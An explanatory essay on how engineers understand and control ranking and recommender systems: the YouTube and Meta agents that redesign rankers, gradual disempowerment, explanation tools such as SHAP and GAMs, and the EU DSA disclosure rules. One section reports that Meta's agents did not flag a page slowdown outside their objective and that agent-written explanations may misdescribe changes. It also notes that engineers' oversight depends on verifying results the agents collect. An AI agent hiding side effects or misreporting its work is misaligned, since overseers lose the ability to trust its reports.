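The true rates may be even lower, because some successes are luck. Suppose that 10 ideas out of 100 work and the other 90 have no effect. If a test detects 80 percent of real improvements and wrongly reports an improvement for 2.5 percent of the ideas that have no effect, the team will see about 10 successes, and about two of them will be false.

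A low success rate doesn't prove that engineers were ignorant. If a success is worth 20 times the cost of a test, it makes sense to test ideas that have a 10 percent chance of working. Bing and Google were also mature products, so engineers had already used the easy ideas. And the rates don't measure hand-written ranking alone, since companies test things like page layouts too, and Bing's ranker was a learned model.

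Still, the figures make it hard to believe that owners could predict the effects of their changes until neural networks arrived. An engineer can use a readable formula to work out how a change will reorder the results, but not how people will respond, which is what a live experiment measures. Their response depends on habits and wishes that no ranking function describes. If owners lost something when they switched to learned models, it was more likely the ability to trace a bad result to its cause.

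### Agents that change the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording's defence holds only while people still know how the models are trained. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that as organizations use language models in their design and production processes, the models will replace steps that people could survey. Reports from Google and Meta show that this has begun in ranking.

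Both companies use *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two that work on YouTube's ranking models. One proposes changes, trains new models and scores them on past data. The other picks the most promising models once a day, tests them on live traffic and collects the results. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, up from between one and ten when engineers did the work by hand.

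The agents can change the optimization method, the architecture and the *reward*, the formula that turns users' actions into training labels. In 2016, YouTube's engineers chose and revised their objective themselves. Now an agent can search user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and write a new formula. One such formula multiplied the old reward by a factor for whether the user was actively engaging with content, which raised the main measure for one part of YouTube by 0.17 percent. In another case, the agents took two weeks to find settings for four constants in the reward, after engineers had failed for several months.

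Engineers can still read the recipe. The agent usually edits about ten lines of a model definition of about 1,000 lines and adds a short explanation. But a language model wrote the explanation too, and the experiment tests only whether the change works. A successful change can therefore come with a wrong explanation, and an engineer who relies on it will misunderstand her own system.

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that work on a ranker for the search suggestions people see before they type anything. In 31 days, the agents tested 1,097 changes and accepted 325. The final model raised the number of searches by 0.23 percent in a live experiment, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. Some of its components used ideas the team had never tried. The model also made the page slower to appear. The agents' objective didn't include speed, so they didn't raise this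 problem, and people had to decide whether the gain was worth the delay.

Meta keeps a record of every change, including the hypothesis, the code, the training run, the scores and the decision, so engineers can retrace how the model developed. Many hand-tuned formulas are probably much less well documented. But the record of a decision doesn't always contain a good reason for it. The agents accepted a change if it improved the loss by at least 0.0005 compared with an unchanged model trained in the same round. Li and colleagues based this threshold on the average difference between past runs of unchanged models. If those differences follow a bell curve, about one useless change in five would pass by chance.

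The total improvement was 0.0224, about 45 times the threshold, so it can hardly be noise. It is less certain that each component helped. Li and colleagues treat the 325 acceptances only as decisions made during a search, and report that some of the changes they kept made the model worse, so an engineer may find no good reason for a particular layer.

People also had to correct the agents' goal. In an earlier version, the agents optimized a measure of click prediction that gave too much credit for easy cases, where users were obviously heading for a particular page. Engineers noticed that gains on this measure didn't reliably carry over to live use. They replaced it with one that weights predicting clicks at 0.3 and predicting what people do afterwards at 0.7. After the agents' changes to the optimization method failed eight times in a row, a person told them to work on the architecture instead.

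| Decision | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of success | People | People |
| Training objective | Agents can rewrite the reward | Agents can change the weights on its parts |
| Architecture | Agents | Agents |
| Starting live experiments | Agents | People |
| Final review | People | People |

*AutoLR* (2026) describes a similar system in production, in which agents work alone from the research proposal to the finished candidate, while engineers remain in charge of live tests and full launches.

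Agents do not yet seem to have displaced much human knowledge. A company may run dozens of ad models, and *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) notes that engineers have time to try only a small share of the possible techniques on them. Agents that fill this gap are doing work nobody did before. In *AutoRSE* (2026), researchers gave agents a strong published recommender and 12 hours to improve it. Most of the improvements were engineering refinements, and the agents rarely changed the core algorithm, so a trained engineer would still recognize the result.

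AI also writes much of the other software at these companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share has probably grown since then.

Engineers may keep the code but gradually stop understanding it. At Meta, 325 changes were accepted in 31 days, or about ten a day. An engineer could read that many, but she would know less about them than if she had tried the alternatives and seen them fail. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to concentrate on guardrails and long-term goals, and Li and colleagues think the new role demands deeper expertise. Neither group explains how engineers will gain this expertise once agents run the experiments that engineers used to learn from.

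### Does losing understanding mean losing power?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover by AI. Their main concern is that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need will weaken if AI does the work instead.

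This loss is harder to resist when people don't understand the systems involved. If AI-run systems become too complex to follow, citizens can't criticize their decisions effectively and regulators can't make informed rules. Officials may need another AI system to help review an AI system's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans in areas such as law and science.

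They expect competition, however, to discourage close human oversight, because a company that insists on it will fall behind one that doesn't. A rival whose engineers ran every experiment by hand would test a tenth to a hundredth as many ideas as YouTube, according to YouTube's figures.

However, a company can control a system that its engineers don't understand. Google could cap DeepRank's influence without knowing exactly what it had learned, and people at Google and Facebook set the weights on learned predictions. The companies kept their power, while advertisers, publishers and users had little say. United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* describes such unequal knowledge as a new source of power that is rapidly becoming concentrated. It adds that human institutions have always been opaque too, but people can question and appeal a human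 decision more easily.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may concentrate power in a few people, but think a lot of power could also pass to AI systems. They cite an essay in which Millidge argues that owning capital doesn't guarantee power during rapid technological growth. English landowners were in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people with aims of their own, so the example is weak evidence that a company will lose power to its ranking software. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress.

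Owners who don't understand how a system works could still lose some control over it if they have no independent way to check whether it serves their purposes. Twitter could check by comparing results with a control group that had the unranked feed. At YouTube, an agent runs the live experiments and collects the results that engineers review, so the engineers' control depends partly on whether anyone verifies those results separately.

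## Explanation tools and what they restore

An engineer who knows how her team trained a ranker may still not know why it put one page above another. Engineers use explanation tools to find out. Most of these tools run the trained model on altered inputs and report which signals seem to have changed the score. Others examine the values inside a neural network. Some teams instead train a ranker that is simple enough to read.

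### Dividing one score among its signals

Consider again the small network in which freshness helps only pages that match the query:

score = 3 × match + 4 × max(0, match + freshness − 1)

A new page that matches the query scores 7. An engineer can run the network with some signals set to 0 to see what each signal contributed.

| Signals switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Match only | 3 |
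| Freshness only | 0 |
| Both | 7 |

If she switches on match first, match adds 3 points and freshness then adds 4. In the opposite order, freshness adds nothing and match adds 7. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, is a signal's average contribution over all possible orders, so match gets (3 + 7)/2 = 5 points and freshness gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

With M signals, the Shapley value of signal i is:

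φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other signals. |S| is the number of signals in S, and f(S) is the score when the model is given only those signals. The factorial factor is the share of all orderings of the signals in which exactly the signals in S come before signal i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) covers explanations that give each signal one number and add the numbers up. It shows that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers add up to the model's score, a missing signal gets zero, and a signal's number never falls if the model changes so that the signal contributes at least as much as before, whichever other signals are present.

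These conditions make the division fair, but it is still a convention. Four of the page's seven points exist only because match and freshness occur together, and the Shapley value gives half of them to each. Without freshness the page would lose all four, though an engineer who reads "freshness: 2 points" might expect it to lose only two.

### SHAP and LIME

Shapley values are hard to compute for a real ranker. With 20 signals there are more than a million sets of signals to try, and most models can't score a page with some of its signals missing. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, replaces each unknown signal with its average value. If half of all pages match the query and half are fresh, independently of each other, the average score is 2.5. It is 5 for pages known to match and 3.5 for pages known to be fresh. On these figures, match gets 3 points and freshness 1.5, which add up to the 4.5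 points the page scores above average. The earlier figures, 5 and 2, compared the same page with an empty one, so an engineer has to know which comparison her tool makes.

Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any kind of model, tries only a sample of the sets of signals and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. Lundberg and Lee worked out how much each set must count in the fit for the result to approximate Shapley values. With four signals, a set of one or three counts twice as much as a set of two.

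*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP as an extension of SHAP for tree-based models. When a tree splits on a known signal, the program follows the page's own branch. When the signal is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training pages that took each. A tree with leaves worth 7, 3 and 0 can reproduce the small network, and Tree SHAP gives the same attributions for it, 3 and 1.5 points. For a boosted model, the program adds up each signal's attributions across thousands of trees and gives the engineer one number per signal.

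LIME, an earlier method, also fits a simple model to altered versions of the page, but it gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. If the weight halves with each signal removed, LIME gives match 5.7 points and freshness 2.7. With the fitted constant, these add up to 6.6, but the network's score is 7. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, so its explanations can fail to add up or shift in unintuitive ways.

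How a tool fills in unknown signals also matters when signals occur together. In the ranker whose training pages always had links and visits together, one version gave 6 points for links and none for visits, and another gave 3 for each. If half of the pages are popular, a popular page scores 3 points above average in both versions. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it takes into account that a page with links must also have visits, so it gives each signal 1.5 points in both versions. Their usual shortcut treats the signals as independent, so it gives links all 3 points in the first version and each signal 1.5 points in the second. The shortcut relies on pages that don't exist in the data, but an engineer can use it to tell which version she has.

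SHAP is therefore useful for diagnosis, particularly for finding a broken signal that contributes far too much. Engineers can't reliably use it to predict the effect of changing a signal, and it helps them repair the model only by indicating where the problem might be.

### Why one score doesn't explain an order

A ranking depends on differences between pages' scores, so a signal can supply most of every page's score without affecting the order. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) demonstrated this with an artificial ranker for job candidates. The ranker added up scores for skills, experience and grades, and multiplied the total by 0.1 if the candidate lacked the minimum requirements. It also had two deliberate biases. It multiplied the scores of candidates from one university by 0.7, and exempted candidates from another university from the minimum requirements.

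In one test search, every candidate met the requirements. Suppose three of them score 2.4, 2.0 and 1.5. If a tool replaces the first candidate's requirements signal with "not met", that candidate's score drops to 0.24, so the signal looks very important. But making the same replacement for all three gives 0.24, 0.20 and 0.15, which leaves their order unchanged. In the test, ordinary SHAP wrongly treated the signal as important to the ranking.

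RankingSHAP hides the same signals for all items, ranks the items again and measures how similar the new order is to the old one. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of items still in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. If one of three pairs is reversed, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. RankingSHAP then computes Shapley values for tau instead of a score. It correctly gave the requirements signal a value close to zero.

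Heuss and colleagues tested three explanation methods on five searches. Only RankingSHAP gave the university more weight when it was the reason the ranker placed an otherwise excellent candidate lower. The test was small and used an invented ranker, but it suggests that an engineer learns more by comparing the explanations of two searches than by reading either alone.

In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) give signals credit for a ranking's quality, measured by NDCG, rather than its order. They say RankingSHAP breaks all four of their conditions for explaining rankings, while Heuss and colleagues say RankingSHAP inherits the conditions that define SHAP. Both claims can be true because the two methods assign credit for different things. If a signal only swaps two equally relevant pages, it changes the order but not NDCG, so RankingSHAP gives it credit and RankSHAP gives it none.

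In tests with language-model rankers on two public collections, RankSHAP did 26 percent better than the best earlier method on a measure of fidelity. But RankSHAP relies on NDCG, which requires relevance judgments that engineers often don't have. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest inferring relevance from the ranker's own scores when judgments are missing. The explanation then can't reveal that the ranker has misjudged a page, because the ranker's own scores determine what counts as relevant.

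### Rankers that people can read

A *generalised additive model*, or GAM, learns one curve per signal and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each signal its own curve and adds up the results. The curves can bend, so a GAM is more flexible than a weighted sum, but no signal changes the effect of another. An engineer can plot each curve and see how that signal affects every page's score. *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to ranking at Google, with a small neural network for each curve.

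A separate curve for a fact about the search, such as the user's region, would add the same number of points to every item in the list and leave the order unchanged. Zhuang and colleagues therefore used such facts to set the weights on the other curves. For example, distance might count for more in a search for a hotel than in one for a convention centre. On data from the Chrome Web Store, where people choose browser extensions, weighting the curves this way raised NDCG for the top ten results from 0.389 to 0.428.

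In *ILMART*, Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022) built a readable version of LambdaMART in which each tree may use only one signal or one of a limited number of chosen pairs. Both groups tested their models on WEB30K, a public Microsoft collection with 136 signals. The first two rows below come from Zhuang and colleagues and the rest from Lucchese and colleagues.

| Ranker | What an engineer can plot | NDCG, top ten |
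|---|---|---|
| Neural GAM | 136 curves | 0.451 |
| Ordinary neural network | Nothing comparable | 0.473 |
| ILMART without pairs | 79 curves | 0.471 |
| ILMART with pairs | 79 curves and 46 heat maps | 0.496 |
| Unrestricted LambdaMART | Nothing comparable | about 0.52 |

The neural GAM's NDCG was about 5 percent lower than the ordinary network's. ILMART without pairs scored nearly 10 percent below LambdaMART, and adding 46 pairs recovered about half of that loss. Even 5 percent would be a large loss for a company whose engineers care about tenths of a percent. The training objective affected NDCG more than readability did, though. When Zhuang and colleagues trained the neural GAM to predict relevance grades instead of the order, its NDCG was only 0.365.

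They also replaced each learned curve with five straight segments. NDCG fell by about 0.01 on WEB30K and hardly at all on Yahoo's data, and the model ran 17 to 23 times faster. The resulting curves resemble those that Google's search engineers shape by hand and fit to data, except that a program places the bends.

An additive ranker does well on all three tests of understanding. An engineer can compare two pages curve by curve, ignoring signals that have the same value for both. She can also predict how a new curve will reorder a list, and edit a curve directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves, and a study in which seven data scientists who already used GAMs at work tried editing five features. A study of that size can show whether people can use the tool, but not how often their edits would improve a ranker.

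Readability also depends on how many plots an engineer has to read. ILMART's 79 curves and 46 heat maps summarize 1,365 trees, and an engineer could study all 125 plots in a few days. Twitter's 2023 ranker has thousands of features, too many to study this way.

Zhuang and colleagues also fed the curves' outputs into an ordinary neural network, and its NDCG rose to 0.482, better than either model alone. A team that wants only accuracy may therefore train a readable model and then use it as part of a larger model that engineers can't read.

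### Reasons for salespeople at LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses explanation tools in a product that helps its own sales staff decide which customer accounts to approach first. Learned models predict which customers are likely to buy more or leave. *CrystalCandle* (2021) describes the system that gives written reasons for those predictions. It takes a model's output, finds the most important features with a method such as SHAP or LIME, looks up a readable description of each and fills in a sentence. A later paper, *Unlocking Sales Growth* (2023), describes the system's use in ranking accounts and adds a faster version of Tree SHAP to its explanation methods.

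By the end of 2020, LinkedIn was showing six kinds of CrystalCandle-based recommendations to more than 5,000 sales representatives, who looked after over three million accounts. These figures are good evidence that a business can provide explanations at scale, but they don't measure whether the explanations were correct.

The sentences also leave out the choices made in calculating the numbers. Suppose the model gives a customer a high score because it has both hired many people and used the product heavily. Separate sentences about hiring and use suggest two separate reasons, when the score depends on the combination. A salesperson can still start a sensible conversation with either sentence, but an engineer who relied on them to decide which feature to remove from the model could make a serious mistake.

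### Do explanations help people?

The evidence on whether people understand such explanations is mixed. According to *NODE-GAM* (2021), Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that people answered questions more accurately with a GAM than with SHAP, were more confident in the explanations and found the task less demanding. This favours models that are readable from the start, such as GAMs, over explanations added afterwards, such as SHAP, at least where the loss of predictive accuracy is acceptable.

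A readable model doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran preregistered, randomized experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone saw predictions from models that worked identically, but only some people could see how the model worked. The number of input features also varied.

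People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information.

Predicting what a model will do is evidently a different skill from catching its errors. The participants were judging individual predictions, and engineers who work on one ranker for years may cope better with the detail. Still, the result is a concern for companies that rely on reviewers to approve a ranking change after reading its explanation, because a reviewer could follow every term and miss that the answer was wrong.

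### When explanations disagree

Kernel SHAP, LIME and similar tools can give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed practitioners, 84 percent of whom had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. They also ran an online study. In 86 percent of its responses, people either resolved a disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve it.

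Rankers have the same problem. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers changed the reference values that stood for missing signals and got only weakly correlated attributions for the same query. An engineer who compares a page with an empty page today and with an average page tomorrow might wrongly conclude that the ranker has changed.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, and treats explanations as one source of evidence alongside ordinary testing. Agreement would make explanations less confusing for engineers, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

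Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a more fundamental reason for caution in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their results apply to methods that are *complete*, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score, and *linear*, meaning that in a model without interactions each signal's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties. They prove that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only such attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as telling whether raising a signal would raise the score, or whether the score depends on the signal at all near the current input.

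The proof relies on pairs of models that have identical attributions but behave differently near the input in question. The small network illustrates the difficulty. A fresh page that doesn't match the query scores 0, and would score 0 if it were old. But measured against the average page, its freshness gets +0.5. Learning that the page is fresh raises the expected score from 2.5 to 3.5 if we don't know whether it matches, and adds nothing if we know it doesn't. The attribution averages these two effects, so the half point comes from other pages, where freshness helps.

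An attribution of zero can mislead too. If a ranker gives 10 points for each occurrence of the query word, and the average page has three occurrences, the word count gets an attribution of zero on a page with exactly three, even though one more occurrence would add 10 points.

The theorem covers the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues say users can do better if they can assume more about the model or the data, and a trained ranker isn't an arbitrary network. But they also found failures in the average case, in theory for a family of simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

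One recommendation is to decide exactly what one wants to know about a model and then run it many times to find out. To test how freshness affects a page's score, for example, an engineer can change the page's date and score it again. The company's engineers can do this easily, but advertisers and users usually can't, so they depend on whatever explanation the company gives them.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes checking whether SHAP is suitable for a dataset by training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM easily matches the complex model's accuracy, SHAP's explanations can generally be trusted on that data, though a team could then often just use the GAM. If the GAM can't match it, the interactions probably matter too much for one number per signal to describe them. By this standard, engineers should be wary of SHAP on WEB30K, where additive models fell 5 to 10 percent short.

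### Looking for concepts inside the network

All these methods describe a ranker in terms of its input signals, which doesn't help much when the input is a raw history of actions. So researchers have begun to look for meaningful quantities inside the network.

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a ranker on two nearly identical pages, the second of which contains an extra query word. She copies the activity of one component from the second run into the first. If the pages originally score 5.0 and 6.0, and this alone raises the first score to 5.6, the component carries much of the effect of the extra word.

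*MechIR* (2025) provides software for such experiments and demonstrates it on 1,000 examples from a public test collection. Several components of a *cross-encoder*, a ranker that reads the query and the page together, responded consistently to matching words. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) traces how signals pass between components of a cross-encoder. It concludes that the network computes a version of BM25 that also recognizes words with similar meanings. BM25 is a standard formula based on how often the query words occur on a page and how rare they are. If other rankers work the same way, part of what a neural network learns from data is close to a formula that search engineers already knew how to write.

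Engineers can use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for concepts in an embedding without specifying them in advance. It converts the embedding into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then produces an approximate copy of the embedding from that list. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the copy. Because only a few numbers can be nonzero at once, each tends to represent something specific.

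Suppose a recommender's embeddings have two entries, and the autoencoder has found three concepts: football (1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and documentaries (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder represents a user at (2.2, 1.6) as 2 parts documentaries and 1 part football. An engineer thinks the user is seeing too many documentaries and turns that concept down from 2 to 0.5, which moves the user to (1.3, 0.4).

| Video | Score before | Score after |
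|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Football | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Cooking | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Football now comes first, as she intended. But the cooking video has lost three quarters of its score, because the directions for cooking and documentaries overlap. The same embedding can also be described as 2.2 parts football and 1.6 parts cooking. Real embeddings have far more dimensions and the overlaps can be smaller, but engineers still have to check for side effects.

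*Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to a search model that, like Google's RankEmbed, compares the embeddings of queries and documents. Retrieval was nearly as accurate with the sparse features as with the original embeddings, so the features had kept most of the information the model used. Changing some of the features could make the search favour documents written from a particular perspective. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) treats each sparse feature as a concept, describes it in words, tests the descriptions on people, and uses the concepts themselves to retrieve documents.

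Others have done the same with recommenders. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) automatically writes a description of each concept from item titles and categories, then gives the description a confidence score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) trains a transformer only on sequences of items that users chose, and extracts concepts from one of its middle layers. The transformer processes a user's history in a similar way to Meta's HSTU and X's ranker, but a model trained from scratch on one research dataset is much easier to study than either.

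In *From Knots to Knobs* (2026), people could recognize many of the concepts, even though training used no information about what the items were. The researchers labelled the concepts and turned them into a control panel for steering recommendations. The recommender was about as accurate with the autoencoder as without it. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses similar controls against popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular.

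These results are encouraging for prediction, because turning a labelled concept up or down changed the recommendations in the direction the label suggested. They are weaker evidence for repair, because an engineer at Kuaishou would also want to know what else changed and whether people would have enjoyed the videos they no longer saw. A label such as "documentaries" may fit the items that activate a concept most strongly but fit the others badly, and the same may be true of the DeepRank components that Google names after older signals. The embeddings also change when the company retrains its recommender, so somebody has to find and label the concepts again.

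### What the EU requires platforms to disclose

People outside these companies can't run or inspect the rankers, so the European Union has tried to help them by law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain individual advertisements and how their recommenders work in general (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025).

For each ad, Article 26 requires a platform to give the viewer meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who sees it and, where applicable, how to change them. Platforms commonly do this in a notice headed "Why am I seeing this ad?" The notice might say that the advertiser wanted to reach people aged 25 to 40 in Berlin. That would be true of everyone in that group, including people who saw a different ad because the click model gave this one a lower probability for them. *EU law and emotion data* (2023) expects the notices to be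 vague about sensitive inputs as well. A platform that selected ads by people's emotions would be unlikely to say which emotion it had detected.

Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between options, the control must be easy to find. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

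Lawyers and engineers don't agree on what a main parameter is. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) raised the problem while the law was still a proposal. On X, the phrase could mean the user's history, the 15 predicted actions, the weights on them or the parameters of the transformer. A statement that the feed depends on "your activity" would be accurate but give users almost no information, far less than the weights that X published.

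*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) argues that the duty to give reasons presupposes a human thought process behind the weights, rather than a function that a machine derived from correlations. Facebook could have met this duty for its weight on emoji reactions, because its staff chose that weight for a reason. Companies that find their weights by automatic search would struggle to do so, and Kuaishou's learned score may have no fixed weight to give a reason for.

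Critics also doubt that the statements inform anyone. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) agrees with several legal scholars that a few vague sentences in the terms of service hardly count as transparency. YouTube's help page for video makers is clear and accurate, but it gives no weights and commits the company to little. YouTube could retrain its ranker every day, and change the order of most people's recommendations, without having to change the page.

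The DSA also requires independent audits, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how auditors from the same firm, EY, checked compliance with the duty to give users control. At YouTube, they changed the options, inspected the recommendations before and after, and concluded that users' choices did influence the main parameters. This is a simple test of prediction, since it compares what a control should do with what it does. At Facebook and Instagram, they confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach, which would have been true even if it had no effect on the feed.
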